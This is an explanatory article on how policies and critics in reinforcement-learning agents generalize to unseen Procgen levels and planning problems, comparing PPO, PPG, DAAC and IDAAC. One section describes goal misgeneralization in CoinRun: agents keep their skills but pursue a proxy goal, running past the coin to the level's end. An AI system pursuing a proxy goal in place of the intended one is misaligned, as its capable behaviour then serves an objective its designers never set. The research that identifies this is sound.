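# How policies and value functions generalize differently under distribution shift

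## What are policies and value functions, and how is their generalization measured?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting in an environment and receiving numerical rewards. Many agents have two learned parts. The policy, or actor, maps an observation to a probability for each available action. The value function, or critic, maps an observation to a prediction of the reward still to come. Both usually learn from the same experience and often share most of one neural network. They can still respond quite differently to distribution shift, which is any difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets afterwards.

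The difference matters for engineering because errors in the policy can cause errors in the value function, and vice versa. It also matters for predicting what a trained agent will do. If the policy and value function seem to have learned different goals, an observer has to decide which one better predicts the agent's behavior.

### One agent in one game

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the player starts at the far left of a level and must get past saws, pacing enemies and chasms to reach a coin at the far right. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse et al., 2019) included it in Procgen, a suite of 16 games whose levels come from a generator instead of a human designer. The generator turns an integer, called the seed, into one level with its own layout, obstacles and appearance.

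At every time step in CoinRun, the agent receives an observation, which is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, and picks one of 15 actions. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Nothing else gives a reward. The state is the full condition of the game, which together with the action determines what happens next. The observation doesn't always identify the state, because the current version of CoinRun does not display the player's velocity, so one image of the player in mid-air fits several states.

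The return is the reward added up from some moment to the end of the episode. Researchers usually discount it, multiplying each later reward by a further factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Cobbe and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999, so a coin 100 steps away counts for about 9.05 instead of 10. Three more quantities follow from the return. For a policy $\pi$, the value of a state is the average discounted return from there on. Q is the same average once the first action is fixed, and the advantage is the difference:

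$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

A positive advantage means that the action beats the policy's own average in that state.

A simplified version of CoinRun has three platforms in a row, with the coin just past the last one. On each platform the agent can jump right or step down into a pit, which ends the episode with no reward. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and a half-trained policy jumps with probability 0.8 on every platform. Jumping from the last platform collects the coin, which is worth 10, so the value there is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Jumping from the middle platform earns no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 8, so Q for jumping is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 and the value is 0.8 × 7.2 = 5.76. The same calculation applies to the first platform.

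| Platform | V | Q (jump) | Q (step down) | A (jump) | A (step down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.15 | 5.18 | 0 | 1.04 | −4.15 |
| Middle | 5.76 | 7.20 | 0 | 1.44 | −5.76 |
| Last | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0 | 2.00 | −8.00 |

The best action is the same on all three platforms, but the value nearly doubles from first to last. A policy can output "jump" without any feature that tells the platforms apart, but a critic needs such a feature to get the values right. This is a toy example of the policy-value asymmetry, the claim that predicting values accurately requires level-specific information that choosing good actions does not.

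### One round of training

Most of the Procgen experiments on this question use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a training method from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between playing and learning. With the settings that Cobbe and colleagues chose for the easy version of Procgen, each round begins with the current policy playing 64 copies of the game in parallel for 256 steps each, which gives 16,384 steps of experience.

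The critic then enters, to score the actions. For each step the training program computes how far things turned out better or worse than predicted:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A jump from the middle platform to the last gives 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5.76 = 1.44, which matches the advantage in the table because the critic's values are correct. If the critic estimated the last platform's value as 4 instead of 8, the same good jump would score 3.6 − 5.76 = −2.16, and an update based on this score would make jumping less likely.

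To soften this dependence, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed adding in the later $\delta$ terms with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is just the one-step score, which is biased when the critic is wrong. With $\lambda = 1$, the sum equals the actual discounted return minus $V(s_t)$, so the critic's errors no longer bias the policy's update, but the estimate is much noisier. Cobbe and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$.

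Next comes the policy. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the updated policy gives to the recorded action, divided by the probability it had when the agent took it. PPO maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action with a positive score gains probability until the ratio reaches 1.2, and an action with a negative score loses probability until the ratio reaches 0.8. Moving the ratio past either limit doesn't increase the formula's value. This clipping keeps one batch of experience from badly damaging the policy.

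The critic learns from the same batch. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction and a target, which many implementations compute by adding $\hat{A}_t$ to the critic's earlier prediction. For any $\lambda$ below 1, the target therefore depends partly on the critic's own predictions for later states. This is a form of temporal-difference learning, which trains a value function towards the reward received plus its own prediction for the next state. After three passes over the data, the program discards the batch and uses the updated policy to play the next round. A full run of 25 million steps takes about 1,500 rounds.

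The critic always affects the policy through the scores $\hat{A}_t$. When the two share a network, the critic also affects the policy through the representation, the internal features from which the policy computes its output. PPO then optimizes one objective, the policy term minus a multiple of the critic's loss, plus a small bonus for varied actions, so the critic's errors also change these features. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, described sharing as standard practice for agents that learn from pixels. With separate, or "decoupled", networks, the critic affects the policy only through $\hat{A}_t$.

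Once training ends, both routes close. A frozen agent is one whose weights no longer change while it acts, and a frozen PPO agent computes action probabilities from the image, samples an action and repeats. Someone could delete the critic's output layer without altering a single move. (Agents that act by picking the action with the highest Q are another matter, since for them the value function is the policy.)

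The critic is not needed after training, so some designs give it information that the policy lacks. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with a critic that could read the reference answer, which the policy never saw, and then discarded the critic. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) trained a simulated floating robot with eight thrusters, giving the exact state of every broken thruster to the critic but not to the policy. With four thrusters failing, a simple policy trained this way reached its target in 66.4% of episodes, against 4.8% for a baseline that had trained without any failures. Part of that gap may therefore come from practice with broken thrusters rather than from the better-informed critic.

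### Testing on levels the agent has not seen

In Procgen's easy setting, researchers train an agent on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps and then test it on the full distribution of levels the generator can produce. The hard setting uses 500 levels and 200 million steps. The games are deterministic once the seed is fixed, so an agent could memorize its training levels, and to a large extent agents do. Cobbe and colleagues varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 levels and found strong overfitting to small sets in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores.

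That difference has a name, the generalization gap:

$$\text{gap}(\pi) = \text{average return on training levels} - \text{average return on unseen levels}$$

In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk and colleagues (2021) point out that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a generalization gap of zero. They recommend treating test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement. To average across games, Cobbe and colleagues rescale each score so that a floor becomes 0 and a ceiling becomes 1. In CoinRun, the ceiling is 10 and the floor is 5, the score of a policy trained with its observations masked out, so an average return of 8 becomes 0.6.

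All this concerns one kind of shift, where training and test levels use different seeds but come from the same generator, and so from the same distribution. Changing the generator is a harsher test because a regularity that held throughout training no longer holds. Moving a robot from a simulator to the real world is a familiar example of this second kind of shift.

CoinRun shows why the distinction matters. Its generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end earn the same reward in every level it produces, including those unseen in training. Testing on new levels from the same generator therefore cannot distinguish an agent with one goal from an agent with the other. Going right is a proxy objective, meaning one that coincided with reward in training but can diverge from it later. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization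 in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two goals by changing the generator to put the coin at random accessible places.

An agent can score badly in such a test because of a capability failure or goal misgeneralization. In a capability failure, it stops doing anything sensible. In CoinRun, for example, it dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. An agent whose goal has misgeneralized still dodges saws and jumps over chasms, but it runs past the coin to the far wall. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as low reward in the new environment from an agent that still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward function.

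They also give a formal version. Take the path $\tau$ that the agent followed, and compute its probability under two models. In the agent model, something pursued an unknown reward function $R$, and one averages over candidates for $R$. In the device model, an arbitrary fixed rule turned states into actions, and one averages over rules:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

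Here $\eta$ is the prior weight of each candidate. Goal misgeneralization is low test reward together with $p_{\text{agt}} > p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. The test worked as intended in a small grid world, where the probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's former location and 0.067 for a policy that had memorized one route and moved randomly elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the sums become intractable in large environments, so goal misgeneralization in games like CoinRun is judged by watching behaviour in levels built to separate the candidate goals. Either way, the definition concerns only behaviour, not what the network represents internally.

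### Three ways to generalize differently

Researchers who report that a policy and a critic generalize differently may mean that the two differ in the size of their errors, the features their outputs depend on, or the goal each seems to embody. A result about one of these differences may not hold for the others.

For the size of errors, the policy's measure is its return on training and unseen levels. The critic's is the difference between its predictions and the discounted returns that the agent then collects, usually squared and averaged. Another common measure is explained variance,

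$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(\text{target} - V)}{\text{Var}(\text{target})}$$

which equals 1 for a perfect fit. It has two traps. A critic that is too high by the same amount everywhere loses nothing, since a constant does not change a variance. The target matters as well. Qi and colleagues saw explained variance climb rapidly towards 1 while training remained unstable, because the target contained the critic's own earlier predictions. Measured against the reward that the model actually obtained, the number became reasonable.

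The features behind an output are harder to get at. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, used mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $Z$ is the representation and $L$ the identity of the training level, then

$$I(Z;L) = H(Z) + H(L) - H(Z,L)$$

where $H$ is entropy, or uncertainty. With 200 equally common levels, features that always reveal the level score about 7.6 bits, and features with the same distribution in every level score zero. Garcin and colleagues estimate the same kind of quantity for how much the features reveal about future reward, about the action taken between two consecutive observations, and about which observation follows which. Since the method needs only a set of features, it applies equally to actor and critic, and this is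 the one sense of the three in which the two parts get a score on a common scale. A high score shows that information is present in the features. It does not show that the output depends on it.

Researchers infer goals differently for the policy and the critic. For the policy, they build levels where candidate goals point to different places and see where the agent goes. The critic doesn't choose actions, so Langosco and colleagues fed it images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view, and looked at which ones received high values. In CoinRun the inferred goals differed, even though the policy and critic came from the same training run. Calling the critic's pattern of high outputs a "goal" is an interpretation, and a looser one than for the policy, because the agent doesn't use those outputs to choose actions once training has stopped.

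Error sizes are the least safe thing to compare between a policy and a critic. A policy's return is measured in points of reward and a critic's loss in points squared, so multiplying every reward by ten raises the return tenfold and the loss a hundredfold. Rescaling would not be enough, because chance variation in the reward collected gives even a perfect critic an error. On the last of the three platforms, for example, the agent collects 10 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, so a perfect critic predicts 8 and has an average squared error of 16.

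The critic's target also changes when the policy changes. Suppose a new level looks unfamiliar and the policy jumps with probability 0.5 instead of 0.8. The true value of the first platform drops from 4.15 to about 1.01. A critic that still outputs 4.15 now has a large error because the policy got worse. A rise in the critic's error on unseen levels can therefore come partly from a change in the policy.

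Errors in policies and value functions also have different consequences. A policy that picks the right action 99% of the time survives a run of 100 deadly jumps only about 37% of the time, so small errors compound into a large loss of return. Large shifts in value can be harmless. Schulman et al. (2015) showed that a reward function can be modified to shift the value of every state by an arbitrary amount without changing any advantage, which leaves the ranking of actions the same.

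An agent can do better on one of the two measures and worse on the other. Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents with shared networks on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels scored higher on unseen ones but finished training with a higher value loss, so ranking the agents by lowest value loss would have put them in the wrong order.

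## Why can predicting value take more information than choosing an action?

### Two levels that begin alike

Raileanu and Fergus argue for the policy-value asymmetry using two levels of Ninja, a Procgen platform game in which the goal always lies somewhere to the right. The player, platform and bombs are in equivalent places in both opening frames, and only the background differs, black in one level and blue in the other. Moving right is the best opening action in both. But a standard PPO agent takes 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one, and the opening frames don't show how far away the goal is.

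Reaching the goal earns 10, and nothing else earns a reward. With a discount factor of 0.999, the two opening frames have these values:

$$V_{\text{black}} = 10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76, \qquad V_{\text{blue}} = 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51$$

A policy can treat the two frames as identical without performing any worse. A critic that does so must output one value for both, and the best compromise, 9.64, is off by about 0.13 for each. Training keeps penalizing that error, so it favours any image feature that distinguishes the two levels, such as the background colour. The background pattern also varies slightly within a level, so a network can use it to estimate the remaining steps at any point.

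None of this carries over to a new level, which may have a blue background and still be short. Background colour doesn't affect the return and was only correlated with level length in the training set.

Length makes only a small difference here, about 2.6%. Difficulty probably matters more. The PPO agents that Raileanu and Fergus trained on 200 Ninja levels averaged 7.3 on those levels, so they missed the goal in roughly a quarter of their episodes. A level's value ranges from 0 if the agent always dies to nearly 10 if it always finishes. If the opening frame doesn't show the dangerous part, the critic again needs some other cue to predict the level's value.

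Raileanu and Fergus also argue that when the policy and critic share a network, the critic's cues enter the shared representation and the policy overfits to them. For the two Ninja levels, it is hard to dispute that predicting value takes more information than choosing an action, but whether that extra information harms the policy has to be tested by experiment.

### What the critics had learned

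If critics fit their training levels by memorizing them, the fit should get worse when there are too many levels to memorize. That would explain why, in most Procgen games, the agents that Raileanu and Fergus trained on more levels finished with a higher value loss, even though they scored higher on unseen levels. In a single environment, by contrast, a lower value loss tends to go with a better agent. The differences in loss can be modest. The slides for Raileanu and Fergus's conference talk list a test score of 5.9 with a value loss of 0.2, and a test score of 8.8 with a loss of 0.3.

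Raileanu and Fergus also followed the critic's predictions through an episode. In a Ninja level that the agent finishes, the true value climbs by about 0.01 per step, because $0.999^n$ is close to $1 - 0.001n$ when $n$ is small. The predictions of an agent trained on 200 levels also climbed in a nearly straight line. Most frames don't show the goal, so the network must have found some other sign of how many steps remained. The predictions of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not follow such a line. They plotted one level each from CoinRun, Climber and Jumper and got the same result.

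When an opening frame doesn't show the end of the level, a critic has no good basis for valuing it much higher than another. As another check, Raileanu and Fergus measured how widely the predicted values varied across the opening frames of 200 levels that all of the agents had trained on. The spread generally shrank as the training set grew in Climber, Jumper and Ninja, which they chose because the effect is most apparent there.

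The advantage behaves differently from the value. Suppose the agent does nothing for one step at the start of a Ninja level and then plays as before. If the delay is harmless, it costs only one extra step of discounting:

$$A(\text{wait}) = \gamma V - V = -(1-\gamma)V$$

The advantage comes to −0.0098 in the black level and −0.0095 in the blue one. The values differ by 0.25 and the advantages by 0.00025. Raileanu and Fergus plotted both quantities and found that the true and predicted advantages of the "do nothing" action were about the same in the two levels. They also trained DAAC, an agent with separate policy and value networks, whose policy network learns to predict advantages. Its predicted advantages showed no clear trend over an episode, while its critic's values still rose linearly.

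But the advantage also contains level-specific information. In both Ninja levels, the advantage of waiting is exactly 0.1% of the value, so it varies by the same proportion as the value. In the three-platform version of CoinRun, the advantage of jumping nearly doubles from the first platform to the last, as does the value. The advantage in Ninja seems less prone to overfitting because its level-specific part is so small that a network gains almost nothing by fitting it. Raileanu and Fergus say they lack a firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage improves generalization.

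### Other explanations for the correlation

When the total number of training steps is fixed, adding levels reduces the practice an agent gets on each one. A run of 25 million steps gives an agent about 125,000 steps on each of 200 levels, but only 2,500 on each of 10,000. With more levels, the critic has more values to fit and less practice on each, so its loss would probably rise even if it had its own network. The policy would probably generalize better even without a critic, because it trains on more varied levels. Value loss and test score would then rise together without either affecting the other, so their correlation is weak evidence that accurate value prediction harms a policy in a shared network.

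A more direct test changes only the background. Raileanu and Fergus took 1,000 frames from 20 training levels in the games Ninja, Jumper and Climber, and redrew each frame with ten other backgrounds. The features of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels changed more than those of DAAC. In some cases, the features of a PPO agent trained on 10,000 levels changed less than those of either. These results support the idea that a small training set leads a shared network to encode the background.

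The action probabilities, however, did not differ significantly between the methods. Raileanu and Fergus call this part of the test inconclusive. Several Procgen actions do the same thing (in Ninja, two actions move the player right), so probability can shift between them without changing the player's behaviour. The test showed that the features contained background information, but not that this information led to worse actions.

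The argument also depends on the screen showing only part of the level. If it showed the whole level, a critic could in principle work out the distance to the goal without using the colour. If all levels were equally long and equally hard, their opening frames would have the same value. Without discounting, every frame would have a value of 10 if the agent always finished. Raileanu and Fergus expect their approach to help most where the agent sees only part of the environment, must reach one of a set of goal states, and plays episodes of varying length, such as when navigating different layouts.

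In some tasks, choosing an action takes more information than predicting value. Suppose a sign shows which of two doors hides a prize of 10. A policy must use the sign to pick the right door every time, but the critic for that policy can output 10 without using the sign. Predicting value therefore takes more information only in some tasks, including many platform games.

### When the critic has too little information

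A critic that can't distinguish one level from another has a problem of its own. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, studied training in which one policy and one critic serve many environments. Suppose the same input $s$ can come from several environments, and environment $z$ produced it with probability $q_z(s)$. A critic that minimizes squared error without access to $z$ learns the average of the environments' values, and every advantage shifts by the difference:

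$$\bar V(s) = \sum_z q_z(s)\,V_z(s), \qquad A_{\text{shared}} = A_{\text{own}} + \big(V_z(s) - \bar V(s)\big)$$

Here $A_{\text{own}}$ is the advantage measured against the environment's own value.

A small bandit, a task with one decision and an immediate reward, illustrates the effect. It has two equally common environments. In environment A, the left action gives a reward of 1 and the right action 0.5. In environment B, left gives 10 and right gives 9. The policy doesn't observe which environment it is in and picks each action half the time. Its value is 0.75 in A and 9.5 in B, so a critic shared by both environments predicts the average, 5.125.

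| Environment | Action | Reward | Advantage against own value | Advantage against shared value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 1 | +0.25 | −4.125 |
| A | Right | 0.5 | −0.25 | −4.625 |
| B | Left | 10 | +0.5 | +4.875 |
| B | Right | 9 | −0.5 | +3.875 |

Left is the better action in both environments, but the shared value gives left a large negative advantage in A and right a large positive one in B. Suppose each update changes the log-odds of the chosen action by 0.1 times its advantage. One sample of left in A then raises the probability of left from 50% to 50.6% if the critic uses the correct value for A, but lowers it to 39.8% if the critic uses the shared value.

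The errors cancel on average, so across the four equally likely samples, either critic moves the log-odds towards left by a mean of 0.0375. Liu and colleagues proved that, in bandits where one action is best in every environment, training reaches the best policy with either kind of baseline. When the baseline is each environment's own value, every update after some point raises the probability of the best action. With a shared baseline, if the best action's reward differs between environments, some updates keep lowering that probability however long training runs, although by less as the policy improves. In the example above, about half of all updates would eventually lower it. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, so these setbacks can lead to a worse final policy.

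Longer episodes soften the problem. In generalized advantage estimation, the critic's error at one step partly cancels its error at the next. If the shared critic is wrong by the same amount $e$ at every step, a formula that Liu and colleagues derive implies that advantages far from the end of a long episode shift by

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\lambda}\,e$$

which is about 2% of $e$ with the usual Procgen settings. At the final step there is no later prediction to offset the error, and the whole of $e$ remains. Errors that vary along the episode don't cancel so neatly either.

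Liu and colleagues' remedy is to give the critic, but not the policy, a label for the environment each sample came from. One of their designs computes common features for all environments, then applies a separate output layer for each. They first tried it on two versions of CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with gravity set to 10 and 50. The observation doesn't include gravity. With separate output layers, the average return approached the maximum of 200, while the ordinary shared critic did worse and varied more between runs. When both versions had the same gravity, the designs performed about equally. Extra output layers didn't help when every sample went through the same one, so the gain came from the labels and not from a bigger network.

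Liu and colleagues trained on 100 terrains in BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot task, and tested on 100 new ones. The final average return on the new terrains was 90.7 with the ordinary critic and 190.4 with a critic that had a separate output layer for each training terrain. The policy and critic had separate networks, so the improvement cannot have come from better shared features. Better advantage estimates are the more likely explanation. When the policy was also given the terrain's identity, which had helped the critic, returns collapsed on both the training terrains and the new ones.

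The Procgen experiments are the most relevant to the earlier correlation. Liu and colleagues trained on 200 levels per game, half easy and half hard, with the policy and critic sharing most of a network. Separate output layers raised the normalized return on 600 unseen levels by an average of 40.8% across the 16 games. The return rose from 3.39 to 4.39 in Ninja but fell slightly in Heist and Plunder. The critic with separate output layers ended with a lower value loss than the ordinary critic in 11 of the 16 games. So with the number of levels held fixed, a more accurate critic was often accompanied by better generalization, even in a shared network.

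This doesn't refute Raileanu and Fergus's account. A separate output layer for each level can hold that level's peculiarities, so the shared features may not need to encode them. Their account would predict an improvement for that reason, while Liu and colleagues' account predicts one because the advantages become more accurate. The Procgen results can't distinguish between these explanations. The benefit is probably also larger than it would be in the standard setting, because mixing easy and hard levels widens the differences in value.

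### When nothing is hidden

In Ninja, the critic's difficulty comes from information missing from the screen. Classical planning removes that difficulty because each problem gives the full state as a list of facts. Each action has a known result, and the task is to reach a goal. A domain is a family of related problems. In the Blocksworld domain, for example, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, and problems differ in the number of blocks and their arrangement. Researchers train on small problems and test on larger ones. The value function usually predicts the remaining cost, so lower values are better.

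Predicting value can still take more computation than choosing an action. A simple policy solves every Blocksworld problem by putting all the blocks on the table, then building the required towers from the bottom up. Finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Predicting the length of the shortest plan is therefore much harder than acting well enough to succeed. The critic in an actor-critic method makes an easier prediction, because it estimates the number of moves the current policy will take rather than the fewest possible. For the simple policy above, this requires little more than counting blocks.

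In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2023), a policy generalized slightly better than the critic trained alongside it. The two shared features but had separate output layers, and they trained on Blocksworld problems with four to seven blocks. The policy then solved all 49 test problems, which had up to 20 blocks. Ignoring the policy and always moving to the next state with the lowest predicted cost failed on three problems under one of the two training methods. All three had eight blocks, and in each the policy and critic disagreed about the best move.

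Ståhlberg and colleagues' results in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, suggest that the choice of what to predict matters more. Logistics has compact policies that solve every problem but none that always finds the shortest plan. A policy trained to minimize expected cost solved only 8 of 22 test problems, partly because the network couldn't determine whether a package was already in the right city. Adding that fact to the state raised the success rate to 91%, but the plans were about 4.5 times as long as the best ones. When they then changed the objective from the expected cost to the probability of reaching the goal without going in circles, the success rate rose to 100% and the plans were only 11% longer than the best.

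In another domain, Spanner, an inaccurate critic limited the policy. The agent collects spanners along a corridor and uses them to tighten nuts at the far end, and some mistakes make the goal unreachable. Policies trained with a neural critic solved 68% of the test set, failing on problems with more spanners or nuts than they had trained on. When Ståhlberg and colleagues replaced the neural critic with exact values during training, the policy solved every test problem. They concluded that the original training had not sampled enough states from which the goal is unreachable.

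Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026), in *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, compared V with Q, with no separate policy network. The networks learned to predict the remaining cost from optimal plans that a conventional planner produced for small problems. An agent using V evaluates every possible next state and moves to the best, while one using Q evaluates all the actions from the current state in one pass. Using Q took between a quarter and an eighteenth of the time on average, depending on the network. But across ten domains and three network designs, the plain Q functions mostly generalized worst. In Ferry, where the training problems had at most 25 objects, the best design could handle 100 objects with V, the limit of the test, but only 30 with Q.

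The Q functions had learned their training targets well. On the planner's chosen actions, the average error was between 0.54 and 2.15, depending on the design. But the data contained no targets for the other actions, and the networks tended to give those nearly the same cost, so choosing between them was close to random.

Müller and colleagues added a penalty whenever the predicted cost of an action the planner had not chosen was less than one unit above the optimal cost. This target is sometimes wrong, since several actions can be equally good. Even so, with the best network design, the modified Q functions reached the 100-object limit in seven of the ten domains, compared with two for V. They chose far better actions on larger problems than the plain Q functions did, although they predicted the training costs of the planner's own actions slightly less accurately, with an average error of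 0.70 compared with 0.54.

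## Does giving the policy its own network help it in new levels?

If the critic's loss makes a shared network learn level-specific cues, the obvious remedy is to give the policy its own network. But the policy's network then no longer receives gradients from the critic's loss. In a shared network, those gradients provide much of the training for the features that the policy uses.

The last platform of the simplified CoinRun shows how much of its learning signal the policy can lose. Suppose the policy jumps there with probability 0.99, so the platform's value is 9.9. Each sample moves the log-odds of jumping in proportion to the advantage, multiplied by 0.01 after a jump and by −0.99 after a step into the pit. A jump has an advantage of 0.1, so it contributes 0.001. A step into the pit has an advantage of −9.9, so it contributes about 9.8. The policy therefore learns almost nothing from 99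 samples in 100, and noise in the advantage estimates can easily outweigh their contribution.

The critic's loss has a target for every frame. If the critic still predicts 5 for this platform, each of those 99 jumps produces a large correction, which passes back through the layers that detect platforms and pits, and the policy needs to detect those too. But the same gradients may also train a shared network to detect the background colours that predicted value in the Ninja example. Three methods from 2020 and 2021 were designed to keep the useful part of this signal without the harmful part.

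### Phasic Policy Gradient

In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) gave the policy and the critic separate networks. Their method, PPG, alternates between a policy phase and an auxiliary phase that also trains the policy's network to predict value.

The policy phase consists of 32 rounds of PPO. In each round, the agent plays to collect new data, and the program then trains the policy network for one pass over that data with PPO's clipped objective and the value network for one pass with a squared-error loss. It also stores every observation with its value target. No value gradient reaches the policy network during this phase.

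In the auxiliary phase, the program trains an extra output layer on the policy network to predict value. It uses all the stored data and the loss

$$L_{\text{joint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_{\text{aux}}(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}})^2\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big]$$

The left-hand term is value distillation, which trains the policy's features to predict value. The right-hand term penalizes changes to the policy, using the KL divergence to measure how far the action probabilities have moved since the phase began. If the old policy jumped with probability 0.8, a change to 0.7 gives a divergence of about 0.026 and a change to 0.5 gives about 0.19. Cobbe and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and made six passes over the stored data, during which they also trained the separate critic further. The algorithm doesn't use the extra value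 output to choose actions or compute advantages.

Each round in the experiments collected 65,536 steps, so each auxiliary phase used data from about 2.1 million steps. A run of 100 million steps had about 48 auxiliary phases.

Cobbe and colleagues also varied the training schedule. One pass over the data per round was nearly always best or close to best for the policy, while more auxiliary passes generally helped, up to about six. Running the auxiliary phase too often hurt performance. Ordinary PPO did best with three passes for both the policy and the critic, and the researchers concluded that the extra passes helped only because they trained the critic.

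PPG did almost as well with one network as with two. The single-network version blocked the value gradient from the shared layers during the policy phase and let it through during the auxiliary phase. The timing of the value gradient therefore seems to matter more in PPG than whether the policy and critic have separate weights.

Cobbe and colleagues designed PPG to learn faster, not to generalize better. Keshari (2026) found in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that the released code trains on the full distribution of levels and has no held-out evaluation. Some early evidence about unseen levels came from a NeurIPS 2020 competition on Procgen, where the top two teams in the generalization category both used variants of PPG (*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, 2021).

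### Predicting advantage instead of value

Raileanu and Fergus kept the separate networks but replaced value distillation. In DAAC, short for Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic, the policy network has an extra output that predicts the advantage of the action taken. The policy network maximizes

$$J_{\text{DAAC}} = J_\pi + \alpha_s S - \alpha_a\,\mathbb{E}\big[(A_\theta(s_t,a_t) - \hat{A}_t)^2\big]$$

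where $J_\pi$ is PPO's clipped objective, $S$ is the bonus for varied actions and $\alpha_a$ is 0.25. The target $\hat{A}_t$ is the same advantage estimate that trains the policy. The separate value network learns to predict the discounted reward collected in the rest of the episode.

Advantages barely differed between the two Ninja levels, so predicting them should train the policy's features with less pressure on the network to encode the level. After searching over settings, Raileanu and Fergus chose one pass over the data per round for the policy and nine for the critic.

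IDAAC, with an I for "invariant", adds an adversary. A small network called the discriminator receives the policy's features for two observations from the same episode, $f_i$ and $f_j$, and outputs a probability $D$ that observation $i$ came first. With $y = 1$ if it did and $y = 0$ otherwise, the discriminator minimizes the usual classification loss:

$$L_D = -y\log D(f_i,f_j) - (1-y)\log\big(1-D(f_i,f_j)\big)$$

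The policy network's feature layers train against it, by minimizing

$$L_E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D(f_i,f_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(1-D(f_i,f_j)\big)$$

This loss is smallest, about 0.69, when the discriminator outputs 0.5, which gives no information about the order, and it rises to about 1.20 at an output of 0.9. The full objective is $J_{\text{DAAC}} - \alpha_i L_E$, where $\alpha_i$ is only 0.001. The discriminator's loss updates only the discriminator, and $L_E$ updates only the policy's features.

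The idea is that features which reveal how far an episode has progressed also reveal how many steps remain, which is what a critic memorizes. The adversary discourages the network from encoding cues that change during an episode, such as a background pattern that varies along the level. But it can't remove every level-specific cue. A background that stays blue throughout a level identifies the level without revealing which of two frames came first, so the discriminator doesn't push the network to discard it.

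### The 2021 results

Raileanu and Fergus trained each method in Procgen's easy setting, with ten runs per game. They scaled the scores so that PPO with a shared network gets 100. UCB-DrAC, the previous best method, also builds on PPO and uses altered copies of the training images.

| | PPO | UCB-DrAC | PPG | DAAC | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 100 | 118.9 | 144.5 | 131.0 | 132.2 |
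| Unseen levels | 100 | 139.7 | 152.2 | 162.3 | 163.7 |

"Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" states that DAAC and IDAAC "outperform all the baselines on both train and test", but in its results table PPG scored highest on the training levels. On unseen levels, IDAAC led PPG by 11.5 points. It led DAAC by only 1.4 points, with standard deviations of about 6, so there is little sign that IDAAC's adversary helped overall.

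Each row is relative to PPO's score on the same levels, and PPO scores lower on unseen levels than on training levels. A higher number in the bottom row therefore means that an agent's advantage over PPO was larger on unseen levels, not that the agent did better there than on training levels. PPG's advantage was similar in both rows, so most of its improvement came from learning the game better. IDAAC's advantage was about twice as large on unseen levels.

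The averages conceal large differences between games. The table below gives the raw training score, then the score on unseen levels.

| Game | PPO | PPG | DAAC | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 / 3.7 | 19.9 / 11.2 | 20.1 / 17.8 | 21.8 / 18.5 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 / 24.9 | 49.6 / 47.2 | 38.0 / 36.4 | 38.6 / 37.0 |
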